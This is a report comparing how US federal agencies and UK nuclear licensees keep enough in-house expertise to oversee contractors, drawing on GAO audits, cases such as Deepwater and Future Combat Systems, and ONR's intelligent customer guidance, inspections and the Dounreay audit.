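If an agency finds that it relies too heavily on contractors for a critical function, the office that needs the work should plan with the human capital office to hire or train employees. It also has to involve the acquisition office, which handles the existing contracts, and the budget office, which secures the funding.

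Bringing work back in-house ("insourcing") is only one remedy for overreliance on contractors. Gordon (2011), then head of the procurement office, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of the Honorable Daniel I. Gordon* that agencies could often correct the problem by putting more resources into managing contracts. He did not expect a widespread shift away from contractors. Most agencies had been following many of the letter's principles informally for more than a year without a significant shift.

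Under the letter, once an agency has enough capability to stay in control, it must decide whether employees should do any more of the work by comparing the full cost of using employees with the full cost of using contractors. This makes sense if the agency has judged its capability correctly. If it has overestimated its capability, the comparison could lead it to contract out even more of the expertise it lacks.

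### What auditors found before contracts began

GAO has repeatedly found that officials did not recognise when a contract needed extra oversight. GAO's testimony *Department of Homeland Security* (2007) examined nine cases in which the department had bought professional and management support. None of the officials interviewed knew of the federal requirements for such contracts, and few believed that their own contracts needed enhanced oversight.

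That was before Policy Letter 11-01, but GAO found much the same in a December 2011 report on 12 support contracts at five civilian agencies. Few officials said they had considered whether the contracts included work closely supporting inherently governmental functions. Some later became concerned that their employees lacked the expertise to oversee the contractors, and took steps to address the gap. GAO recommended that OMB set a deadline for agencies to develop better procedures. OMB agreed but never set the deadline.

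The Defense Department's inventory reviews had similar gaps. GAO's *DOD Inventory of Contracted Services* examined 28 contract actions from fiscal year 2013, all for types of service that often support inherently governmental functions. At least 12 appeared to include work closely associated with those functions. The department had identified only one of these before awarding the contract and two during its later review. Because GAO chose risky types of service, the proportion is a poor guide to defence contracts in general, but the results suggest that the department's checks missed most of what they were meant to find.

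In the same year, the Army reported that nearly 80 percent of the $9.7 billion it committed to professional and management support and similar services included closely associated work. The Navy and other defence agencies reported about 13 percent of $10.7 billion. This gap probably reflects how each of them looked for such work more than differences in what their contractors did. The Army had a long-standing review process, and GAO found that it again identified most of the closely associated work across the defence department in the following year's inventory.

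The department issued a checklist in 2018 to help officials recognise such work before awarding a contract, and GAO accepted that this met its recommendation.

The Army and the Air Force did not always stop contractors from doing work that the law reserves for federal employees, even after identifying it. In their inventory reviews for fiscal year 2009, the Army found 1,935 instances of contractors performing these inherently governmental functions and the Air Force found 91. GAO followed up 12 cases from the two services, and in eight of them the contractors were still doing the work. One cause was unclear responsibility for acting on the review results. Army officials also said that a freeze on civilian positions made it difficult to hire replacements.

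### What auditors found during contracts

GAO's most detailed study of oversight is its 2020 audit of the Department of Homeland Security. The department spent $14.7 billion on service contracts in fiscal year 2018, 65 percent of it on services needing heightened management attention. Spending on those services had risen about 58 percent in five years.

The department had introduced a planning tool in 2013, partly to calculate how many federal employees each contract required, and replaced it with a simpler form in March 2019. GAO reviewed 27 completed copies of the new form, nine of which identified closely associated work. None of the nine included a calculation of how many employees would oversee the contractor, and only two described any measures to reduce the risk. Officials were therefore certifying that the agency had enough internal capacity, as the form required, without calculating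 how many employees it needed.

Auditors also examined eight contracts in depth and interviewed the officials responsible. For six of the contracts, the officials could not name any extra steps they had taken in response to the need for heightened attention. They checked whether the contractor's work was good and on time. Those checks are necessary, but a contractor can pass them while taking over the decisions that its reports are supposed to inform. Acquisition officials in one part of the department said they had relied on the contractor to tell them if it was doing work outside the contract.

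One of the better safeguards was in a contract for help with freedom of information requests. The software allowed only people with a federal employee's credentials to approve a response. This reliably keeps the formal decision with an employee, but it doesn't ensure that the employee reads the response before approving it.

The eight contracts were not a representative sample, so they do not show how common these failings were across the department. But GAO had found similar failings the year before at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile. GAO's *Support Service Contracts* (2019) reported that NNSA identified contracts at high risk of including inherently governmental work, but did not require contracting officers to write down how they planned to oversee them or check whether the planned oversight took place. An unwritten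 plan may be lost if the contracting officer changes during the contract.

### Deepwater

The Coast Guard handed over much of the customer's role in Deepwater, a programme to replace or modernise its ships and aircraft over more than two decades. In June 2002 it hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, as "lead systems integrator". An integrator designs a set of connected systems, then chooses and manages the firms that build the parts. The joint venture could give work to its own parent companies, and the Coast Guard had few people to check its choices. In 2004 GAO warned that the teams managing the programme were understaffed and undertrained, and that the Coast Guard was not holding the integrator properly accountable.

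The most visible failure was a plan to lengthen 49 patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The hulls buckled after the first eight conversions, and the Coast Guard withdrew all eight boats from service in November 2006, having spent nearly $100 million on them. The Justice Department later sued the shipyard over its calculations of hull strength, and the shipyard settled for $8.5 million in 2015.

The Coast Guard did have engineers who could judge the design of the National Security Cutter, the programme's largest new ship, but they had no power to stop it. They warned before construction that the structure might not last for the planned 30 years, and the service went ahead without resolving their concerns. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2007 that the contract had left technical decisions largely to the integrator. An agency therefore needs to check what authority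 its experts have, as well as how many it employs.

Deepwater's estimated cost rose from $17 billion to $24 billion, although much of the increase came from new missions after the attacks of September 2001. In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over the integrator's role. The Coast Guard Authorization Act of 2010 then barred the service, with limited exceptions, from using private lead systems integrators.

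### Future Combat Systems

The Army tried the same arrangement on a larger scale with Future Combat Systems, a planned family of armoured vehicles, drones, robots and sensors connected by a single network. The Army hired Boeing, working with Science Applications International Corporation, as lead systems integrator because it did not think it had the people to manage such a complex programme itself.

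GAO reported in 2007 that the Army and the integrator worked more like partners than like a customer and a supplier. Boeing helped define what the system had to do and chose the companies that would build it. This close relationship gave the Army a detailed view of the work, but GAO was concerned that the Army would find it difficult to judge the integrator's decisions independently when it was so involved in them. The contract also let the integrator earn most of its fee before the main tests of whether the system worked.

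Estimates of the total cost rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion, and some independent estimates were higher. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, proposed cancelling the vehicles. He argued that their design did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan, and complained that the fee structure gave the government little leverage over costs. The department ended the programme that June after spending about $18 billion, though some of the technology went to other Army projects.

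The use of an integrator explains only part of this. The Army had committed itself to immature technology and a very ambitious schedule, and it might have done so even with a larger programme office. But a better-staffed office would have had a better chance of finding out earlier that the plan was failing.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2008, Congress barred the Defense Department from awarding new contracts for lead systems integrator functions on major systems, starting in October 2010. The same act created a fund to recruit and train the department's acquisition staff. Congress evidently saw that the ban alone would not fix the staff shortage that had led the Army to use lead systems integrators.

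### Why agencies fall short

Under the policy letter, the agency that wants the contractor also decides whether it has enough staff to oversee the contractor. If it admits a shortage, it could have to delay the work or find money for new posts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined one category of its own contracts and concluded that there were no significant performance problems and that the contractors were not performing inherently governmental functions. That conclusion may well have been right, but an agency that lacks expertise may not recognize what it lacks, and its self-assessment would then be just as reassuring.

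Self-assessments can also be incomplete. Defense Department components send letters certifying that they have reviewed their inventories, and one year GAO found that none of the letters covered all six elements required by the department's guidance. For fiscal year 2014, 21 of 40 letters did. Congress had told the military departments in 2011 to use the inventories to decide how many staff they needed, but they still had no plans to do so.

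An agency that knows it is short of staff may still be unable to hire. Congress limits the number of federal employees at NNSA, and the limit was 1,690 when GAO reported in September 2019. The agency's spending on professional support contracts rose by nearly 40 percent between fiscal years 2010 and 2018, to about $193 million. Officials attributed the rise to larger budgets, more work on modernising nuclear weapons and a lower staff limit. An agency that has the work and the money but cannot add employees tends to use contractors, which gives its existing employees more contractors to oversee.

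Federal pay makes it especially hard to keep staff with scarce technical skills. The 1962 Bell Report recommended higher government salaries, but the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff, was capped at $195,200 in 2025. An experienced software engineer can earn far more at a large technology company. Agencies have some authority to pay more, and many people accept lower pay for public service, but contractors can usually offer higher salaries to the people best qualified to check their work.

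Finally, the agency can continue the work without satisfying anyone outside it. ONR can use a licence condition to stop a UK licensee's reorganisation. GAO can only audit and recommend, usually years after the agency awarded the contract. In 2020 Homeland Security rejected four of the six recommendations in the audit of its service contracts. Officials said that the department had matured since introducing its earlier planning tool and that staff now knew how to plan oversight. Yet when the auditors asked for the staffing calculations that the tool required for 75 contracts, the department could not produce them for 25.

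### Staff cuts since January 2025

The federal workforce has since shrunk substantially. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 major agencies, where nearly 378,000 employees left during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. The total workforce fell by nearly 256,000, or more than 11 percent, between December 2024 and January 2026. Reductions ranged from about 1 percent at Homeland Security to over 45 percent at the Department of Education.

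These figures do not show how many of the people who left oversaw contractors, or how much expertise the government lost. According to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026), the Defense Department had 78,375 fewer civilian employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of 9.9 percent. The department froze most hiring and offered employees paid leave if they agreed to resign.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency did not receive a general exemption from the freeze for its auditors, who examine contractors' costs. It had to keep requesting individual exemptions, and in August 2025 it asked to hire 40 auditors, warning of financial losses if audits were disrupted. The agency had protected its auditors from the government-wide resignation offer, but it did not try to exempt them from the department's own offer because the Secretary of Defense had said that exemptions should be rare, and auditors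 made up too much of the agency's workforce for that.

Some components also had to eliminate a position for every employee who applied to resign under the government-wide offer, even if the component refused the application. Under Policy Letter 11-01, capability depends on filled positions, so this requirement could reduce an office's future capability even if the employee stayed.

Federal law requires the Defense Department to analyse the effects of planned civilian reductions on seven matters, including workload and readiness. The ability to oversee contractors is not one of the seven, although an analysis of workload might cover it. GAO reviewed 12 components and found that some may not have fully carried out the analysis for the resignation programmes. Congress has since extended the requirement to reductions or realignments that affect 50 or more employees and are made outside the normal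 budget process.

Contractors also have reasons to worry about the cuts. *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026), a note on the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, points out that the affected organisations include those that administer contracts, audit them and pay the bills.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages about 8,500 federal properties, pushed out about half of its public buildings workforce in 2025 without analysing which skills it needed, according to Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* (2026). Other agencies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to contact and had to delay projects.

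### Losing and hiring technologists

The government also lost some of the people best placed to judge software suppliers. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, an in-house team that helped other agencies build and buy software. The White House's US Digital Service, which did similar work on urgent problems, had become the US DOGE Service in January, and 21 of its staff resigned together in February.

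In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists, most early in their careers, for two-year terms. They could give agencies skills that have long been scarce. But many software contracts last longer than two years, and under the policy letter, overseers should remain available until a contract ends. An agency that relies on these recruits will need a plan for passing on their knowledge.

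### The case for fewer staff and commercial buying

The administration argues that a smaller workforce can do more important work better. The Secretary of Defense said the cuts would streamline operations, improve readiness and put critical missions first. Some early evidence supports this. Officials from eight of the 12 defence components that GAO examined reported measurable benefits, and the Defense Logistics Agency said that automating its personnel work had cut manual tasks by 30 percent. But officials from nine of the 12 also reported problems, such as strained capacity, and some said it was too early to judge. GAO interviewed them between June and September 2025, before many of those who had agreed to resign had left.

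The administration has also ended many contracts, including some with large consulting firms. An agency that buys less advice needs fewer people to evaluate it, so a fall in staff numbers does not by itself show that contractors have gained influence. Testing that would require comparing the number of capable overseers with the amount and difficulty of the remaining contracted work, and GAO's workforce figures do not allow this.

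The argument for commercial buying is stronger. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to prefer commercial products and services to custom-made ones where possible, on the grounds that unnecessary custom requirements waste money and cause delays. Deepwater and Future Combat Systems were both custom projects, in which the government had to judge designs that nobody had built before. An agency needs less engineering expertise to buy an ordinary product with thousands of other customers, because it can rely partly on their experience and more easily replace a supplier that fails.

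This works less well as the product becomes more specific to the agency's decisions. Thousands of employers using a payroll package provide a fairly relevant test of it, because they all need to pay people correctly. Software that helps an agency decide who qualifies for a benefit may run on a popular commercial platform, but other customers will not have tested the agency's eligibility rules. The agency still needs someone who understands those rules well enough to notice when the software applies them wrongly.

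## How a UK nuclear licensee proves it can oversee its contractors

Like a US agency, a UK nuclear licensee has to judge its own ability to oversee contractors, but it also has to justify that judgment to an outside regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licensee identifies the posts that matter for nuclear safety, shows that competent people fill them, and explains what it would do if those people left. ONR's inspectors then check whether the organisation works that way in practice.

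### From the licence condition to the licensee's procedures

Licence Condition 36 requires a licensee to have adequate money and people, as well as procedures ("arrangements") for controlling changes to its structure or resources. These arrangements must classify each proposed change by its safety significance and require documents justifying it. ONR can require the licensee to submit any part of the arrangements for approval, and the licensee cannot then alter that part without ONR's agreement.

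Suppose a licensee wants to disband its structural engineering team and hire a consultancy to do the work. ONR expects the licensee to scrutinise the proposal according to its "unmitigated" effect on safety, meaning the harm the change could do without any safeguards. The licensee therefore can't avoid scrutiny by promising that the safeguards will work. It would have to justify the change, monitor the handover and review the result.

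Even replacing one employee with a contractor triggers the change procedure under ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), a guide for inspectors, though replacing one qualified employee with another need not. A US agency that replaced an employee with a contractor might not notice the change until its next yearly inventory of service contracts, and perhaps not even then.

Other licence conditions apply to contracted work. Anyone whose work may affect nuclear safety on the site, including suppliers' staff working abroad, must be a "suitably qualified and experienced person". Only people the licensee has formally appointed may control and supervise operations that may affect safety.

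### The seven principles on contractors

ONR's guide to intelligent customer capability, usually cited by its reference number, NS-TAST-GD-049, has seven principles. Under these, a licensee should:

1. maintain a core safety capability;
2. remain accountable for contractors' work and in control of it;
3. have a policy on which work to do in-house and which to buy;
4. maintain an intelligent customer capability, recorded on its nuclear baseline, for all contracted work that may affect nuclear safety;
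5. give such work only to competent contractors with adequate resources and sound management;
6. make sure contractors' staff understand how their work affects nuclear safety;
7. check that the work meets the required standard in practice.

The core safety capability includes managers and operators as well as technical experts. One part of it is the "design authority", the function responsible for understanding the plant's design and keeping it sound. The licensee must show that the capability can survive foreseeable losses. If it borrows staff from a parent company, for example, the parent must not be able to take them back, individually or as a group, unless the licensee has arranged replacements.

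The firm that designed a new power station's reactor may at first know far more about it than the licensee does. ONR accepts this before construction, but it never counts the designer as part of the core safety capability, however long the designer stays involved. The licensee needs a plan for how much of the designer's knowledge to acquire and by when, and enough people from the start to act as an intelligent customer for the designer's services.

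The second principle follows from the law, which does not let a licensee delegate its responsibility for complying with the licence. ONR is more concerned when a licensee contracts out the management of an activity than when it contracts out some of the tasks. If contractors perform functions central to safe operation, inspectors should check that the licensee can still "make and enact its own decisions on safety matters". The ability to enact decisions is important, as the Coast Guard's engineers on Deepwater could make such a judgment but not act on it.

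The third principle calls for a "make or buy" policy that considers both the immediate and long-term effects of using contractors. Commercial considerations may influence the choice but should not override safety. ONR recognises that an established licensee may have come to rely on contractors without a coherent policy, in which case it has to justify that reliance. Inspectors also look for evidence that the policy affects decisions, such as a service that the licensee kept in-house on safety grounds although buying it would have been cheaper.

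Under the fourth principle, intelligent customer capability belongs to the organisation as a whole, so one person need not have all of it. An engineer might write the specification, a site supervisor might watch the work, and a safety specialist might accept the result. ONR expects the licensee to appoint these people formally, tell them their responsibilities, and formally hand over their duties when they leave or a project enters a new phase. These roles typically arise in areas such as design, maintenance, procurement and IT management.

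Under the remaining principles, contractors' staff should be as well qualified as the licensee's own staff would be for the same role. The same standards apply to subcontractors, and ONR wants licensees to avoid unnecessarily long supply chains. A licensee may supervise a contractor with a good record less closely, but this does not reduce the licensee's legal responsibility for the work.

### Building the nuclear baseline

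The nuclear baseline shows whether the licensee has the people these principles require. It can be a document, a database or a set of linked systems. The industry's own guide, *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, 2025), explains how to build one. The licensee starts by listing the activities it is responsible for and deciding which capabilities to keep and which to buy. It then draws up an organisation chart, identifies the posts and roles that affect nuclear safety, and works out how many people it needs and what competences they must have. Finally, it looks for weaknesses, decides how to deal with them, and keeps the baseline up to date.

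A post is a position on the organisation chart, and a role is a particular responsibility. One person may hold several roles, but nobody should both run an activity and oversee it. The licensee also has to check that each person has enough time for their roles. If overseeing a group of contracts takes 300 working days a year, and each engineer has 150 days left after leave, training and other duties, the licensee needs two engineers for that role, even if the chart shows only one post.

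The baseline should extend below managers to anyone whose work could affect nuclear safety, such as control room staff, maintenance workers and people who write safety documents. According to the forum's guide, too broad a baseline would divert attention from more important roles, so it should leave out work with only a tenuous link to safety, such as catering. The baseline should also describe an organisation that can operate normally and cope with foreseeable events, which takes more people than the minimum needed to shut the plant down safely.

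For each role, the licensee specifies the competence required and keeps evidence that the person in the role has it. ONR expects that person to be realistically able to do the job to the required standard in the time available.

The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum divides contractors and other outside providers into three categories. Embedded contractors, who fill continuing roles needed for safe operation, appear on the baseline. Contractors hired for specific tasks, such as maintaining a crane or writing extra safety cases during a busy period, don't appear on it, but the licensee's people who oversee them do. Providers outside the licensee's control, such as the emergency services, don't appear on it either.

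If the licensee has fewer competent people than the baseline requires, it needs a plan to manage the risk and fill the gap. It can recruit, move staff or use contractors whom its own intelligent customers can oversee. It can also reduce or delay the work. Inspectors ask board members whether they would delay a programme if a capability problem arose and there was no adequate contingency. The US agencies that expanded contracts when they could not hire might have chosen differently if they had been asked the same question.

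### When one person or one supplier holds the knowledge

A licensee can have every post filled and still be close to losing a capability. In the forum's example of a vulnerability analysis, the organisation needs one safety manager and has one, but the post is marked for action because the manager is about to retire and nobody has planned for a replacement.

Suppose a licensee has only one engineer who understands its criticality calculations, which show that nuclear material cannot start an accidental chain reaction. She oversees a specialist firm that does all of them. The baseline lists one intelligent customer role, filled by a competent person, but the analysis should identify two weaknesses: the engineer is a "singleton", the only person with the necessary knowledge, and the licensee depends on a single supplier.

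ONR expects the licensee to assess the second weakness by considering how scarce the service is, how much knowledge of the site it requires, and how easily the licensee could find qualified replacements. Here, the licensee would probably struggle to find them. Another firm might know how to do criticality calculations but need a long time to learn which materials the site holds and how workers move them.

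The licensee could train a successor for the engineer and record what she knows in structured interviews before she leaves. To prepare for losing the supplier, it could give some work to a second firm, strengthen the contract, or plan to bring expertise in-house. It should also know whether its own staff could keep the plant safe while it looked for a replacement.

Some weaknesses take years to fix. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum says criticality specialists are so scarce that some organisations are working together to train more. It also suggests employing or training more specialists in scarce fields than current work requires, so that losing one does not remove the capability. A company trying to reduce its staff, however, may see the extra specialist as an obvious saving. Some licensees review their baselines every quarter and report the results to senior managers, who can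 then see whether the same weakness keeps appearing.

### Matching oversight to risk

Under the "graded approach", a licensee decides how closely to oversee each contractor by considering the work, its risk to nuclear safety, and any surveillance already in place. Repainting an office, for example, needs much less oversight than replacing the filters that stop radioactive dust from escaping.

But whoever assigns the grade has to understand the plant. A contractor might propose a new cable route that looks like routine electrical work but runs past equipment the safety case relies on in a fire. If the person grading the job does not know this, the contract will receive little oversight, and later checks may be too light to reveal the mistake. The licensee therefore needs to use some of its best knowledge at the start, when it decides how much oversight to provide.

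ONR treats the licensee's board as the ultimate intelligent customer. The board should own the policy on contractors, monitor how well their work is going, and make sure important decisions about the core safety capability face robust challenge. ONR also considers it good practice to train board members in what an intelligent customer does.

Directors should be able to find out who in the company can check a contractor's stress calculation, and whether that person has enough time and authority. ONR doesn't ask directors to check it themselves, and few could. The controls the licensee must have under Licence Condition 36 also cover directors. If a reshuffle removes the only board member with nuclear engineering experience, the change could significantly affect safety, and the licensee should assess it as it would any other reorganisation.

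### What inspectors ask

An inspection under Licence Condition 36 can have three stages, which examine whether people understand the arrangements, whether resources are adequate, and how the licensee manages change. Inspectors speak to the board or executives, the manager responsible for the arrangements, other managers and the workforce. They may also visit contractors' premises and consult the licensee's internal regulator, a team that independently challenges safety decisions.

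To test intelligent customer capability, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) pick some contracted work and ask the licensee to explain how it managed that work. The questions below come from ONR's guide on contractors. The evidence is illustrative, because ONR does not prescribe a set of documents.

| What the licensee should be able to explain | Evidence that could support its answer |
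|---|---|
| How it judges when it needs outside expertise | The make-or-buy policy and a recent decision based on it |
| How the work relates to the safety case | An engineer's note identifying the safety claims that depend on the work |
| How it wrote the specification | Drafts with comments by the licensee's own staff |
| How it judged the technical quality of bids | Written assessments, including reasons for rejecting bids |
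| Why this contractor suited this task | Records of the contractor's staff, resources and past performance |
| How it monitored the work's effect on safety | Inspection reports and the changes that followed |
| How it decided that the result was good enough | The questions it asked, the contractor's answers and a formal acceptance |

The most useful evidence is probably a recorded disagreement between the licensee and its contractor. If the licensee's engineer rejected an assumption and the contractor had to redo part of the analysis, the engineer must have understood at least that part. Approvals alone would not show this. A licensee could pad its records with trivial comments, so inspectors also need to ask the engineer about the comments.

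ONR also lists indirect warning signs, including persistent staff shortages, people who stay in roles for a long time without becoming qualified for them, late maintenance, and safety improvements that the licensee has planned but not resourced. Each could have an innocent explanation, such as a technical problem, and inspectors should find out whether it does.

### A safety case written by contractors

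A licensee may hire contractors to write its safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. ONR uses this example to show what an intelligent customer must be able to do. The licensee must make sure that the contractor is qualified, follows an appropriate method, and uses the right data and assumptions. Its own staff must understand the limitations of the analysis, challenge it, and lead the presentation of the argument to ONR, but they do not need to know enough to do the detailed analysis themselves.

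Suppose a contractor has calculated how hot a waste store would get if its cooling fans failed, and concludes that operators would have three days to restore them. To judge this result, the licensee's engineer doesn't need to be able to build the computer model, but she does need to know roughly how much heat the waste produces and to notice if the contractor has assumed that every air vent is open when workers routinely block two of them. She should be able to do a rough calculation that would expose an answer ten times too large, and she should know what depends on the answer, such as whether the site has to keep spare fans.

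Much of this is knowledge of the plant, which the licensee may well know better than the contractor does. Knowledge of how the analysis can go wrong is harder to keep. An engineer who has never done this kind of modelling will probably miss errors that an experienced modeller would catch. Unlike Policy Letter 11-01, ONR's example does not call for employees to keep doing some of the work, but a licensee could sensibly do some of the simpler analyses itself to maintain its engineers' skills.

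The licensee may also bring in outside experts to help it decide whether to accept a contractor's work. That is reasonable for a rare specialism, but the licensee's own staff still need to know enough to choose the expert, ask the right questions, and decide what to do if the expert and the contractor disagree.

Leading the presentation is a fairly good test of the licensee because understanding is difficult to fake under questioning. If the contractor has to answer most of ONR's questions, the licensee probably does not understand its own safety case well enough. A confident engineer could still rehearse a summary, so an inspector might ask what result would have led her to reject the analysis, which she will struggle to answer if she has only learned the conclusion.

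### Does "in house" include contractors?

The guidance is less clear about who may act as the intelligent customer. ONR treats the reference levels of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association as good practice. These require a licensee to keep enough competent staff "in house" to specify, manage and evaluate contractors' safety work. Yet ONR also allows embedded contractors to act as intelligent customers. These positions are compatible only if "in house" means people working within the licensee's organisation and under its control, whoever employs them.

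ONR's baseline guide is somewhat stricter. It directs inspectors to consider whether the licensee has enough employees of its own to retain its intelligent customer and design authority capabilities and to govern nuclear safety. Embedded contractors can therefore fill some of these roles, but a licensee apparently should not rely on them for the whole capability. ONR does not specify an acceptable proportion of contractors.

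This flexibility makes practical sense because a specialist who has worked on a site for ten years through an agency may know the plant much better than a newly hired employee, and excluding her could make the site less safe. But her employer could move her to another client or raise its price. Succession planning and vulnerability analysis help with the risk of losing her. Her employer might also be bidding for the work she is supposed to judge. Training and managing her like an employee does not remove that conflict of interest, so the licensee would do better to have someone else judge that work.

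### How much capability is sufficient?

ONR's guidance sets no minimum number of intelligent customers and gives no formula for calculating one. ONR does not expect a detailed analysis of every task on the baseline, which would be impracticable. It relies more on performance indicators such as maintenance backlogs, excessive working hours and the quality of work.

Such indicators can show that people have too much to do, but are worse at showing whether they understand what they approve. A reviewer who accepts every report on the day it arrives will have no backlog and work normal hours. The amount of rework, one of the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's suggested indicators, will also be low if nobody recognises work that needs redoing. Inspectors still have to talk to the reviewer and examine particular decisions.

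The licensee has to justify its own staffing figure, which is the main protection against a vague standard. A fixed number of staff would be easier to enforce, but it would not measure competence, and licensees would be tempted to employ exactly that many people. ONR does not accept a description of current staffing as proof that it is adequate. An established licensee may be able to rely on a record of good safety and operating performance at that level, but a new one needs other evidence, such as data from similar plants.

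### Recent inspections

ONR rates compliance after an inspection. A green rating means that ONR will take no formal action, though the inspector may still have found shortfalls. At the Heysham 1 power station, the inspector found some unclear operating instructions and weaknesses in ownership and accountability. According to ONR's *Heysham 1* (2026), the station still received a green rating because the shortfalls were not significant, and ONR opened a low-level "regulatory issue" to make sure the station corrected them.

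In July 2026, ONR inspected the intelligent customer arrangements at AWE, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes and maintains the UK's nuclear warheads. According to ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026), the inspector examined a project to refurbish a ventilation system, walked around the site, and spoke to people from the design authority, supply chain, quality, internal regulation and project teams. The inspector compared AWE's arrangements with the guide on contractors and rated them green.

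The inspection shows that ONR uses the guide in practice and talks to the people who perform the role. It is weaker evidence that AWE's staff could catch a serious error, because the inspector sampled only one project and the published summary has no example of AWE challenging a contractor's work. ONR gave the rating under Licence Condition 17 (management systems), not Licence Condition 36, so anyone searching its inspection records for intelligent customer findings needs to check both.

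Ratings under Licence Condition 36 have varied at Sellafield, the large nuclear site in north-west England. ONR rated the site's spent fuel operations amber, which is worse than green, in November 2023 (ONR, 2023) and its nuclear materials facilities green in October 2025 (ONR, *Sellafield*, 2025). A year-long inspection of the site's old waste silos ended in March 2026 with another amber rating for organisational capability, although training and staff qualifications were rated green (ONR, *Sellafield Site*, 2026). Having trained and qualified staff is therefore not always enough to satisfy ONR about a licensee's organisational capability.

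In September 2025, ONR examined whether supervisors at the Torness power station could show they were qualified and experienced. ONR's *Torness* (2026) gives amber ratings for training and qualifications but a green one for the control and supervision of operations.

### Enforcement

When advice is not enough to change a licensee's behaviour, ONR can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline and can be based on a licence condition. In January 2026, ONR served a notice under Licence Condition 28 on EDF, which runs the Hartlepool power station, after pressurised oil escaped during maintenance and two technicians went to hospital (ONR, 2026). ONR found that EDF had not given the technicians the information they needed to work safely, and gave the company until 17 April to comply.

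In a recent case about contractors, ONR relied on general workplace law instead. In April 2025, contractors supervised by Sellafield Ltd, the licensee, were replacing the steel ropes on an overhead crane when the ropes came loose and fell. Nobody was hurt and there was no radiological risk, but the fall could have caused serious harm. In June 2026, ONR (2026) announced an improvement notice against Sellafield Ltd for failings in supervision under the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999. The company has until 13 November 2026 to comply.

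Supervising contractors is part of being an intelligent customer, and ONR held Sellafield responsible for it even though contractors were doing the job. The industry guide leaves tasks like crane maintenance off the nuclear baseline, which makes the licensee's supervisor especially important. The accident was conventional, so it is not evidence that Sellafield lacked the expertise to judge nuclear safety work.

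ONR can also act against the contractors. After finding serious fire safety shortfalls at the Hinkley Point C construction site in December 2025, it served enforcement notices on five firms that jointly oversee mechanical and electrical work there (ONR, *Fire enforcement notices served on Hinkley Point C contractors*, 2026). It also inspects suppliers under a section of the Health and Safety at Work Act that covers manufacturers, and in January 2026 it gave one supplier a green rating (ONR, *Kaefer Jarrow*, 2026). These inspections give a licensee some independent reassurance about its suppliers, but the licensee still has to judge their work for itself.

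### Regulatory reform since 2025

The UK government has been reviewing nuclear regulation since 2025. The review attributed problems in the industry partly to a shortage of qualified people, an ageing workforce, pay and outsourcing to consultants. It also criticised risk aversion, complex procedures and excessive bureaucracy. Those findings could lead reformers in different directions, because licensees may need more in-house expertise while producing fewer documents to prove they have it.

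The reforms do not appear to have changed the basic requirements so far. The inspection guide that ONR reissued in April 2026 still includes the duties to maintain adequate resources and control organisational change, and refers inspectors to the guide on contractors. ONR was using that guide at AWE three months later. It plans to review the inspection guide by April 2027 and the guide on contractors by July 2029.

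To reduce the effect of retirements, the review also considered temporarily increasing ONR's capacity. The UK system depends on inspectors who can tell when a licensee's engineer does not understand her contractor's analysis, and ONR has to recruit those inspectors from the same small pool of specialists as the companies it regulates.

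## What happened when UK nuclear sites and departments lacked in-house expertise

### Dounreay

In 1998, a year before Licence Condition 36 existed, British inspectors examined the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), a government-funded licensee that had let much of its expertise go. Its main task was now to decommission its Dounreay site, on the north coast of Scotland, which had been the country's centre for developing fast-breeder reactors. In May, a digger cut a cable and left the site's Fuel Cycle Area without power for 16 hours, according to The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*. The government shut the plant, and the nuclear and environmental regulators began a joint audit on 1 June. The first item in the audit's terms of reference, which a minister set out in Hansard (1998), was "the effects of contractorisation".

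The auditors concluded that four years of reorganisation had "so weakened the management and technical base" that UKAEA was poorly placed to decommission Dounreay. According to The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay*, the chief inspector called UKAEA "over-dependent" on contractors for key functions. Nuclear Engineering International listed the main weaknesses as more contract staff, the loss of experienced workers, and unclear responsibilities for health and safety.

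The effects were visible on site, where about 1,000 fuel elements were still inside a reactor that had shut down in 1977. Some had jammed, and UKAEA had not yet worked out how to remove them. It also had no comprehensive strategy for its radioactive waste. The auditors found that managers tended to be "self-referencing" and had accepted standards that the rest of the industry would have rejected.

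Outsourcing does not explain all of this. UKAEA had done almost no work on the old reactor for ten years, so the neglect began well before the reorganisations. UKAEA accepted that it needed a "culture change", but stressed that the auditors had found the site under proper control and safe at the time.

The government kept its ban on new commercial reprocessing and would not let UKAEA reprocess material already at Dounreay until it had dealt with every point in the audit. Business Insurance's *Dounreay safety deficient study* (1998) reported that the auditors had made 143 recommendations and that UKAEA had until 30 November to produce a plan. UKAEA had already decided it wanted a stronger in-house management team. But it had contracted out some senior posts, and The Independent reported in June 1998 that UKAEA would bring those posts back in-house only after its contract with the consultancy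 WS Atkins ended in 2001.

According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site*, UKAEA had closed 89 of the recommendations by 2001 and closed the rest by April 2008. The recovery took more than twice as long as the reorganisations that had weakened the site, though many of the later recommendations concerned waste and decommissioning projects that would have taken years anyway.

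### The Magnox contract

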